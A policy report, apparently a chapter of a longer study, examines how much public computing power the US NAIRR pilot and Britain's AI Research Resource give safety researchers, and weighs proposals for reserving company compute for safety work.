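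Congress has not passed a law to create the full resource. President Joe Biden instead ordered a smaller pilot. Federal agencies, universities and companies began designing it in early November 2023, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), and it opened less than three months later. That left no time to build new supercomputers, so the pilot relied mostly on ones that scientists were already using. President Donald Trump later revoked Biden's order, but the pilot kept running, as FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports.

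### Money and legal status in late 2026

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The centre will run one website for all applications, coordinate the suppliers and train users.

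The centre can't spend this money on chips, because the award covers operations and coordination but not research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for bids. Even if it could, $7 million a year would rent only about 290 H100s around the clock at October's transaction price.

NAIRR's chips therefore have to come from other budgets or from donors. NSF's office for research computing spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal year 2025, according to an NSF presentation (2026). The task force's plan would have needed about $430 million a year for NAIRR alone.

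NSF's newest programme, which will spend about $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs, also leaves the cost of chips to others. Local universities, companies, charities and state governments have to secure the computing themselves, according to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that pooling resources this way could reach a scale that no federal programme could achieve alone. Under this arrangement, the hubs will compete with AI companies to buy or rent chips during a shortage. California has also planned its own public cluster, CalCompute.

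NAIRR has supporters in both parties. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for expanding it, according to *Two Years In*, an account by OpenMined, a non-profit that takes part in NAIRR. In 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, and the House has a companion bill. But in September NAIRR still had no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A later NSF director or a tighter budget could end it without a vote on NAIRR itself.

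### How much computing NAIRR has

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of NAIRR slides from January 2026 (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,360 H100s and other chips of the same generation across five supercomputers. It also lists about 900 A100s and some older Nvidia chips. Together, these GPUs can do as much arithmetic as somewhat under 2,000 H100s. They also serve other kinds of science, so NAIRR's users get only part of this capacity.

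OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, at least 850 times as many as NAIRR. In October 2026, a provider in east China advertised a single cluster for rent with 128 servers containing 1,024 H100s, three-quarters of NAIRR's number.

NAIRR may have less computing power now than when it started. CSET estimated its original machines at about 5,000 H100 equivalents in April 2024, but 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to retire that October. Summit is missing from the 2026 list. The practical loss was smaller than Summit's full capacity, because NAIRR projects could use it for only a limited part of its running time. Newer machines have since replaced some of what it offered. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled.

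### How a researcher applies

Suppose a university researcher wants to run the earlier experiment on filtering training data, which involves six models with a billion weights each. Under the rules that Dahan and colleagues describe, her application would go like this:

1. She checks that her team qualifies. The project must involve AI, everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, and the team must make its results openly available. A few machines are open only to US citizens.
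2. If she has never run this kind of training, she can first ask for a start-up allocation, which gives her one machine for up to three months. Reviewers answer within two weeks.
3. She writes up to three pages on her goal, the computing she needs, any help she wants from staff, and her team. Reviewers expect to see the arithmetic, which here is 4 GPUs × 8 days × 24 hours × 6 models = 4,608 GPU-hours.
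4. At least two reviewers read the proposal. They judge whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is feasible and ready to start, whether it needs NAIRR's resources, and whether the team has enough experience.
5. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines. It may reduce the amount or choose a different machine if the first choice is full.
6. She hears the result within three months and waits another one to three weeks for access. She then has 12 months to use her allocation and must report on her progress.

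Her request is probably not unusually large. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across*.

The process seems to have slowed. Reviewers answered applications to the first call every two weeks, while the second call, in May 2024, included a promise of a decision by the end of the month. A wait of up to three months matters little for a study of training data, but a researcher who wants to test a newly released model may find that its successor is already out.

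### Donated credits and government machines

Government supercomputers normally allocate time in GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one server), while companies may offer credits in dollars or tokens. If H100 rental prices rise by half, an allocation of 4,608 GPU-hours stays the same, but a dollar credit buys a third fewer GPU-hours unless the company holds its price. Some donors avoid this by giving hours. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, which would keep 114 GPUs running for a year.

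Donors can also stop contributing. In January 2026, cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause", which left Microsoft, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners. Dahan and colleagues give no reason for the pauses, which came before most of that year's rise in GPU rental prices and so may be unrelated to the shortage. Still, a company gives up more revenue by donating a GPU when it could sell every one it has.

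The donations from OpenAI and Anthropic may be the most useful ones for safety researchers, because no government machine can run those companies' closed models. But every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches proposals to resources, and researchers can keep a proposal from the companies only if they request government resources alone. A researcher who wants free credits to look for flaws in a company's model may therefore have to show that company the plan first.

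### What researchers asked for and what they got

NAIRR received more than 150 proposals in its first round and accepted 35, fewer than one in four, according to Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI*. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, by NSF's count. Bruch's figure of about 900 also includes educators.

Researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. All of the roughly 3,500 Nvidia GPUs on the January 2026 list would need more than three years to deliver that much, even if they did nothing else. The closest figure for supply is from CSET, which found that the first six systems had set aside about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours for AI projects by mid-2024. The two figures don't give a success rate, because NAIRR added machines and donors between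 those dates.

OpenMined takes the 100 million hours as proof of a "massive unmet need". That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the hours are free and researchers may submit several requests. ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on some of the same supercomputers, reported in December 2024 that it had awarded more than four million GPU-hours to 90 projects. The average project received 90% of what it had requested, and ACCESS could have awarded more. So at least before the 2026 shortage, some American researchers could get public GPUs without much trouble if they knew where to apply and could make do with the chips available.

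### The safety priority fades

The instructions for the first call, by the NAIRR Pilot, asked for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". This covered testing AI systems, making them more accurate while controlling bias, interpretability, privacy, resistance to attacks, and ways to ensure that a model "obeys safety guarantees". NAIRR would consider other subjects "secondarily". It never gave safety that position again:

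| Date | Place of safety in NAIRR's priorities |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI comes before all other subjects |
| May 2024 | AI safety, reliability, security and privacy is one of five subject areas, next to cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate |
| January 2026 | "AI interpretability, security and trust" shares one of six focus areas with methods for scientific discovery |
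| September 2026 | "AI interpretability, security and trust" is the last of four goals |

The May 2024 wording comes from the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). Safety therefore lost first place among the focus areas after about four months, under the president who had ordered the pilot, so the change of government can't explain it. By 2026 the list no longer included the word "safety", though much safety research still fits under interpretability, security and trust. The wording matters because reviewers score each proposal partly on how well it matches the focus areas. Safety proposals had an advantage in the first call but now compete on equal terms with proposals on topics such as drug discovery.

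It is hard to say how many safety projects the priority produced. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives examples but no count. Some projects dealt with the safety and security of language models, and others with privacy. Although safety was the round's priority, it also included projects on mapping permafrost damage and identifying farm pests. Someone could roughly count the safety projects from the public list of awards, but would have to decide whether work such as protecting medical images is AI safety.

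Safety researchers were still benefiting from NAIRR in 2026. *NeuronGuard* (August 2026) presents a method for redistributing a language model's safety signals so that its safeguards are harder to remove by ablation (switching off parts of the network). The paper acknowledges two NAIRR awards, which, judging by their numbers, appear to date from 2025 and 2026. If so, the team won support twice after safety had lost its priority. The acknowledgement doesn't state how many GPU-hours the awards provided, so it is unclear whether the team could have managed without them.

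According to NSF, doctoral students at the University of Utah used NAIRR to test whether compressed language models, which need less memory and computing, remain reliable and trustworthy. This is a useful safety question for a public programme to study, since people with little hardware often run compressed models.

### Who uses the national machines

Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the American classification, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, but Brookings found that large research universities also received a considerable share of NAIRR's first awards. Brookings attributed this to the short deadline and a first-come, first-served process, which favoured universities with staff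 who could write a proposal quickly.

R1 universities also employ many of the country's AI researchers, so a large share for them isn't necessarily unfair. But NAIRR's rules can reinforce the pattern, because reviewers look for experience with computing on a similar scale, which is hard to get without a cluster. The start-up allocations should help, because a newcomer can use one to run the tests that a full proposal requires. Brookings wanted NAIRR to go further and hold back some computing time for smaller institutions that apply late. It also warned that many of them lack skilled staff, which more GPUs wouldn't fix.

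### Can outsiders check AI companies with far fewer chips?

In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments, a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubted that public efforts would close the compute gap. NAIRR's record supports that judgement. The gap between its machines and OpenAI's has widened since the pilot began, and NSF's new funding doesn't pay for chips.

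A common reply is that outsiders don't need as much computing as a company to scrutinise its models. The costs of earlier experiments make it possible to test this. NAIRR's 1,360 newest GPUs could provide about 11.9 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly and did nothing else:

| Work | GPU-hours | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| Training six models with a billion weights each | 4,608 | 0.04% |
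| Studying Llama 3.1 405B on 16 GPUs for two weeks | 5,376 | 0.05% |
| Training a set of interpretability tools as large as Gemma Scope | about 90,000 | 0.8% |
| Having AI agents look for fixes to ten faults, with 150 three-day runs on eight GPUs for each fault | 864,000 | 7% |
| Training GPT-4 with every chip at full speed | about 7.7 million | 64% |

The reply is convincing for the first three rows. NAIRR could support dozens of projects like these every year, and testing a closed model through its developer's service uses none of NAIRR's GPUs. NAIRR could support the project in the fourth row only if reviewers were willing to favour it over many others. About 360 teams a year have used NAIRR, and an equal split of all 11.9 million hours would give each team 33,000.

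The reply does not hold for research on how large models acquire dangerous behaviour during training. The last row comes from CSET's estimate for GPT-4. Since chips rarely run at full speed, one training run of that size would probably occupy NAIRR's newest GPUs for more than a year, and a proper comparison needs at least two runs.

Longer tasks are also making evaluations more expensive, but evaluators can meet that cost without training a rival model.

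Outsiders cannot study the internals of a closed model, however many GPUs they have, and NAIRR's arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what each company chooses to offer.

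## Britain's AI Research Resource and the AI Security Institute

The British government guarantees part of its public computing capacity to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models. In the American programme, safety researchers compete with everyone else for time on public machines. Britain's machines belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which is free for British researchers, public bodies and small companies. The government announced the largest, Isambard-AI, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when safety research was one of its priorities.

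### The machines

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) gives its cost as £225 million. It has about four times as many GPUs of that generation as the American programme, but well under 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In November 2025 it was the 11th most powerful supercomputer in the world, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Dawn, the first AIRR machine at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts spending on the two machines at more than about £350 million by 2030.

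Isambard-AI's builders had expected the full machine to be running by the end of 2024. In July 2024 it was still under construction, and around 400 of Dawn's chips were available to early users, according to an answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AIRR opened in July 2025, and by April 2026 neither machine had gained any chips.

The first expansion was at Cambridge, where the government paid £36 million for AMD chips and other equipment to give the centre six times its previous computing power, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The University of Cambridge launched the new machine, Zenith, in June 2026. By November, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* listed Isambard-AI and Zenith as the two AIRR machines and no longer mentioned Dawn.

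Owning chips has protected AIRR's users from rising rents. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about 94 pence per GPU-hour over five years of constant use, not counting electricity and staff. The median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour in October 2026. The government bought Isambard-AI's chips before the shortage, so it still provides as many GPU-hours as before, but the government will have to pay market prices for any new chips.

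### A cancelled expansion and a new target

In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that the previous government had announced them without setting money aside. The projects were a £500 million expansion of AIRR and an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead.

Five months later the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then committed more than £1 billion to the expansion and up to £750 million to a new machine in Edinburgh. About a year after the cancellation, AIRR had got back more than it had lost.

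The Roadmap's target is to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" between 2025 and 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. AIRR would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year to reach the target, while OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If both grew at those rates for five years, the ratio of OpenAI's computing power to AIRR's would become about 50 times as large.

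AIRR was still far from the target in late 2026. Dawn had 16% of AIRR's original chips, and they were slower at AI arithmetic than Isambard-AI's. Even if Dawn's chips had been equally fast, a sixfold increase at Cambridge would have brought AIRR's total to only about 38 exaFLOPS, 9% of the target.

Much of the remaining growth depends on a £750 million machine that the prime minister announced in June 2026. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) shows that the department was still looking for a site for it in late July. The first part should open in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029–30 financial year. The finished machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts of power, whereas OpenAI's data centres already had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

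The new machine may also suit some kinds of safety work better than others. DSIT plans to spend £400 million of the budget on specialised inference chips and the remaining £350 million on established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. Inference chips could run large evaluations of open-weight models, or AI agents like those Anthropic used for safety research. They may be less useful for training experiments and interpretability, because most of the software for that work was written for GPUs.

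### How outside researchers get time

AIRR awards time in GPU-hours. The public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), runs the main routes, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* describe:

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers new to AI supercomputers | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
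| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Researchers in priority fields | 200,000–1 million | 6 months |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and companies in priority fields | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

Training six models with a billion weights each, as in the earlier example, takes 4,608 GPU-hours. A Gateway award would be enough to do this twice. A project as large as Gemma Scope, at about 90,000 GPU-hours, would need one of the last three routes.

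The largest awards came through the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which had up to eight million GPU-hours to give out. That was enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. The selection worked as follows:

1. Every applicant reviewed up to five rival proposals. Anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own chance of an award.
2. UKRI kept reviewers and the proposals they scored in separate pools, so nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor.
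3. Proposals went into three tiers according to their scores. The top tier had first claim on the GPU-hours and the middle tier got what was left, with a partial lottery where there were too few to go round.
4. UKRI and the government department made the final decision.

Successful applicants could start on 24 August, just over five weeks after the deadline, while American applicants may wait up to three months for an answer. But the call was open for only six weeks, according to the update history of the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025). By November the government's page listed only Gateway and Rapid Access, so university researchers who needed more than 10,000 GPU-hours had no listed way to get them. Small companies had one other option in July, the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), which offered up to £400,000 in cloud credits but closed after a week.

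Safety researchers also have to fit their work to other priorities. The open access call favoured medical research, materials, fusion, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An earlier call from the UK government (2025) listed fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. Neither list included AI safety. Researchers could present a safety project as fundamental research or as a new software tool, but in the 2026 call reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they matched the priorities.

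### The institute's reserved capacity

The Roadmap guarantees AISI a "dedicated track" for evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and studying the risks of the most advanced ones, so AISI does not have to enter these calls. It decides how to use its computing time and does not have to convince a panel of scientists that each experiment deserves GPUs. This arrangement is older than the Roadmap. In April 2024, slides from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC, 2024) listed the institute among those with a claim on Isambard's capacity, separately from the government's allocation schemes.

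An early plan would have let the institute help approve other users' projects on Isambard-AI and examine their code, according to PoliticsHome (2025), although nobody had worked out the details. The 2026 guidance for the open access call gives the institute no such role.

AISI can share its access with outsiders. Geodesic Research, a research group that relies on charitable funding, used Isambard-AI for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of the training stage between pre-training and final fine-tuning. According to its acknowledgements, the work was "made possible only by" AISI's support in granting access to the cluster. This is the clearest public evidence that the reserved capacity made a safety project possible. However, people tend to be generous when thanking supporters, and the acknowledgements do not include the number of GPU-hours the group received.

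AISI has also used Isambard-AI for a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Hazell (2026) reports in *UK Sovereign AI* that a senior civil servant described the work at London Tech Week. Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs the machine and has a professional interest in showing that it is useful, but the study is a good example of work that needs control over training.

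The government does not appear to have published the size of AISI's reservation or how much of it the institute has used. Running constantly, Isambard-AI would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. A 1% share would be enough for AISI to carry out five projects the size of Gemma Scope each year, and a 10% share would be enough for more than 50. Because the government's guarantee contains no number, it is even harder to check than OpenAI's 20% promise, and AISI's share could shrink without anyone outside the government noticing.

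### Testing closed models

Isambard-AI is little help with closed models, because AISI, like other outside evaluators, normally has to test them through access their developers grant. A minister told Parliament that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If access depends on that respect, a company that fell out with the institute could withdraw it.

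A foreign government could also interrupt AISI's access to models. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models, and the company responded by withdrawing both from all customers. Hazell uses the episode to argue for British computing. He does not say whether AISI lost access, and a government evaluator might have had separate terms. But more British chips would not have restored access to the models, because Anthropic had the weights.

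It is also unclear how AISI divides its work between Isambard-AI, commercial clouds and developers' own systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public machines meet most of its needs or only a small part of them.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that offers research grants and compute. AISI says the fund has more than £27 million and that its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI says the project can add cloud computing and credits for using companies' models.

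AWS provides the fund's compute, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. One likely reason is that AIRR projects must take place in Britain, while researchers abroad can use AWS as easily as those in Britain. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, GovCon Exec (2026) reports.

At its launch the project had up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Shared equally among the 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. At the median advertised rate for an H100 in October 2026, £83,000 would buy about 32,000 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs, the number a typical academic has, continuously for 11 months. This is far more than most academics get, but about a third of what Gemma Scope needed. The real awards are probably very uneven. The fund also supports fields such as cognitive science, where some projects may need no GPUs. AWS's prices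 may also differ from the median, and the fund's backers may have added credits since the launch.

The cloud credits would together buy about 1.9 million GPU-hours, which Isambard-AI could provide in two weeks. For British projects that need a lot of compute, time on AISI's part of Isambard-AI could therefore be worth far more than the credits.

Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, are among the researchers who won support. Amii (2026) describes their two projects as efforts to make advanced AI systems more trustworthy and secure. There seems to be no public figure for the compute that any project in the round received, including these two, so it is impossible to check whether the credits enabled experiments "beyond typical academic reach", as the fund promises.

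Researchers can seek money and compute from the same fund, so they are less likely to face the common problem of winning a grant and then failing to get chips. But they may still depend on the companies they study. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the fund, and Geodesic used credits from both companies to generate data and score its results, even though it had public GPUs.

### Who else wants the machines

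More than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January 2026, according to another of Narayan's answers, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If they had all used the machine at once in equal shares, each would have had about 16 GPUs. Several science programmes may use large amounts of the machine's time. The open access call alone could use 17% of a year's GPU-hours. UKRI has also set aside six million GPU-hours over three years, about 4% of the machine's capacity, for a group of research fellows, according to its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*.

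The Roadmap promises dedicated capacity to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, as well as to AISI. Each company the unit supports can get up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Ten full awards would use about a fifth of the machine's annual capacity. Most of Hazell's examples of what the machine has achieved come from start-ups, including one that trains biological models for Alzheimer's research.

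Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, consider AI-focused public computers an effective way to support both safety research and a country's AI industry. They see a possible tension between making a country more competitive and serving wider public interests. In Britain the two goals compete for the same chips, and the Roadmap does not explain which has priority if AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit both need more than their share.

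The Roadmap's guarantee is government policy, so a later government could drop it without passing a law. DSIT said it would keep control of the access rules for the £750 million machine, whoever hosts it. By September 2026, the open access guidance referred to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which shared the final decision on awards with UKRI. A department responsible for business and trade might favour companies more, although there is no public evidence that AISI has lost computing time to companies.

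Under the open access guidance, officials can also pause a project to make room for high-priority work or "urgent national requirements", and UKRI tells its fellows that all use of AIRR is subject to the government's objectives. Neither document specifies where AISI ranks. The institute could benefit if it had to study a dangerous open-weight model quickly, but it could also lose time to another emergency.

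A right to interrupt other users' jobs could suit AISI better than a large fixed share of GPUs. The institute's need for chips probably rises and falls with its experiments, so GPUs reserved for it might sit idle between experiments. UKRI can already take back GPU time that its fellows leave unused for long periods. If AISI gave up its idle GPUs on the same terms, it would need a firm right to reclaim them at short notice.

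## Proposals and laws that would set compute aside for safety

Britain's guarantee to the AI Security Institute doesn't specify an amount of compute and isn't legally binding. Four other ideas would help safety researchers get compute: a minimum share of company budgets, a rule that moves chips when AI research becomes dangerous, a public cluster in California, and a better market for renting GPUs. By late November 2026, none of the four had given safety research a legal claim to any chips.

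*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) uses the word "allocation" for policies like these, in which a government steers AI by influencing who gets compute and for which projects. Chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, their owners can refuse access, inspectors can count the chips, and only a few companies make them. Anyone can copy published code, but a GPU that is busy with one experiment can't run another, so somebody has to decide who uses it first. At present, academics and non-profits often lose out to richer bidders.

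The case for putting safety first rests on "differential technological development", the idea that society can lower its risks by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that extra compute is useful only to people with the skills to use it, that subsidised research can itself be risky and needs oversight, and that many economists think it is better to give people cash than goods.

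### One third of the research budget

The best-known spending target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. At the time, an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but safety would get half as much as capabilities if they received all of the other two thirds.

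The category includes making models honest and reliable, understanding how they work, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and defending society against attacks that use AI. It is broad enough that a company could probably count some work it already does for commercial reasons.

The proposal also covers money rather than chips, so a company could meet part of the target by hiring more people, without reallocating any GPUs. The money would come from the existing budgets of companies and funders. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to give outside auditors deep access to advanced models, but they do not explain how anyone would check the one-third share, and their proposal is nonbinding.

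To turn it into a rule about compute, a government would have to choose the pool. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capabilities research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes this split as a starting point. A one-third rule could then lead to any of these results:

| Rule | Where the extra safety compute comes from | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers |
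|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| One third of research compute | Capabilities research | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| One third of research compute | Customers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One third of all compute | Capabilities research | 21.7 | 33.3 | 45 |
| One third of all compute | Customers | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Safety gets between 18.3 and 33.3 units. It gets 25 in the third row because taking chips from customers makes the research pool bigger, and safety has to get a third of that pool.

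A rule that sets safety's share of research compute also has a loophole. The company could leave safety at 5 units, cut capabilities research to 10 and give the other 85 to customers. Safety would then have a third of research compute without gaining any. A company is unlikely to cut its research that far just to comply, but it might get a similar result by relabeling some of its research as product development. A rule that sets safety's share of all compute doesn't have this loophole, though it requires the company to move far more compute to safety.

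Setting aside a third of research compute for safety would raise Anthropic's share more than fivefold from the 6% it reported for a week in July 2026. If half of its compute spending of about $770 million a week went to research, safety spending would rise from roughly $23 million to $128 million a week. A third of all its compute would be about $257 million a week. The 50% is a guess, and research may have had more than half, since Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% to 38% of compute spending.

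### Should customers or capabilities research give up the chips?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model in which a regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI. The regulator cannot reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

Taking chips from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged. Taking them from capabilities research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become free once development is finished. The better source depends partly on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers would end up with more than about 63.5% of the company's compute, it is better to take chips from them now. If they would end up with less, capabilities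 research should contribute too. The size of the research budget also matters, because the same cut delays a larger budget's work less. If research has more than about 64% of the company's compute, it is the better source even if customers could use every chip it frees. Gan thinks this is true of Anthropic, because its 2026 accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. However, some of that 73% may serve free users or staff rather than research.

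The model also assumes that extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of their share:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5% to a third, a 6.7-fold increase, speeds up learning by 79%. Gan also finds that safety should get more of its compute early, because researchers can use what they learn against every later risk. OpenAI could have met its 2023 promise with the opposite schedule, providing more of the compute late.

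In the main example, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% comes from another group's worked example and the square-root formula is an assumption, so these figures are not forecasts. The result also depends on a regulator being able to see how a company uses its chips and to enforce the split.

### A minimum share with published results

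The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) tries to solve the enforcement problem. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that forecasts AI development, and its proposal is one of the most detailed for a compulsory share. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities. The safety share would work like this:

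1. The government sets a low minimum, such as 5%. Little would be lost even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Companies publish the results of every job they run on this compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.
3. Researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that companies publish any progress on capabilities.
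4. The government adjusts the rules until the compute produces progress on safety without too much on capabilities, and then raises the minimum to a level such as 25%.

If companies must publish the research they do on the reserved chips, auditors don't have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety, because a company that used the chips for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

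A company that has to publish its experiments will probably keep its best models and production code out of them, which could make the research less useful. Results from small open models don't always carry over, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its agents' methods in its production training system.

Companies would free up the safety share mainly by cutting capabilities research, and could still earn money from the 70% of their compute that serves customers. They could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations, which could give outside researchers far more than they have now. A quarter of Anthropic's weekly compute spending is about $190 million. At October's transaction price for an H100, that would buy roughly 70 million GPU-hours, almost six times what the newest GPUs in the American public programme could provide in a year.

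The AI Futures Project worked out these ideas in about a week and calls them tentative. It recommends a trial with a minimum of 5% to 20%, partly because nobody yet knows how much companies should have to publish.

### Moving compute when research becomes dangerous

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, responded by proposing a form of pacing in which the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would leave a company alone until it crossed a threshold, then encourage it to move chips and staff to other work.

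That work could be safety research or defences against AI-enabled attacks, but it could also be serving customers or building new applications. A company that crossed a threshold could therefore move every affected chip to paying customers and give safety researchers none. The proposal would still slow the dangerous research, which is its main purpose, but it wouldn't reserve any compute for safety.

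The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write guidelines that set thresholds at which the government would consider acting. No such thresholds exist yet, and crossing one wouldn't oblige the government to act. The guidelines would also cover the right balance between capabilities research and safety work, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the AI companies. The institute doesn't think AI research is automated enough to justify such measures now, but it wants the plan ready in case that changes.

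Companies would bear much of the burden, since they would have to drop research they wanted to do. Taxpayers might also contribute, because the institute wants CAISI to be able to subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, mostly for other work. Even the whole budget would cover only about 18 hours of Anthropic's compute spending, so the subsidies would have to be small or funded separately.

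To check compliance within the United States, the Institute for Progress would rely on the threat of legal action. An agreement with another country would need technical checks, and several are under development:

- Meters in a data centre could measure power use and other signals to work out what kind of job is running.
- Inspectors could run a small sample of jobs again to see whether the results match the company's records.
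- An AI system that both sides trust could examine secret files, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then delete what it had read.

None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The chip shortage affects this work directly because researchers need advanced hardware to build and attack prototypes. The Institute for Progress calls access to that hardware a major bottleneck. A single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster tens of millions. Once the methods work, they should distinguish training from inference more reliably than safety research from capabilities research, because two experiments with different aims can produce the same power readings.

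### California's CalCompute

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. One section sets up a group to design a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute (California Legislature, *CA SB53*). SB 1047, an earlier bill that did not become law, contained the same plan with a deadline one year earlier.

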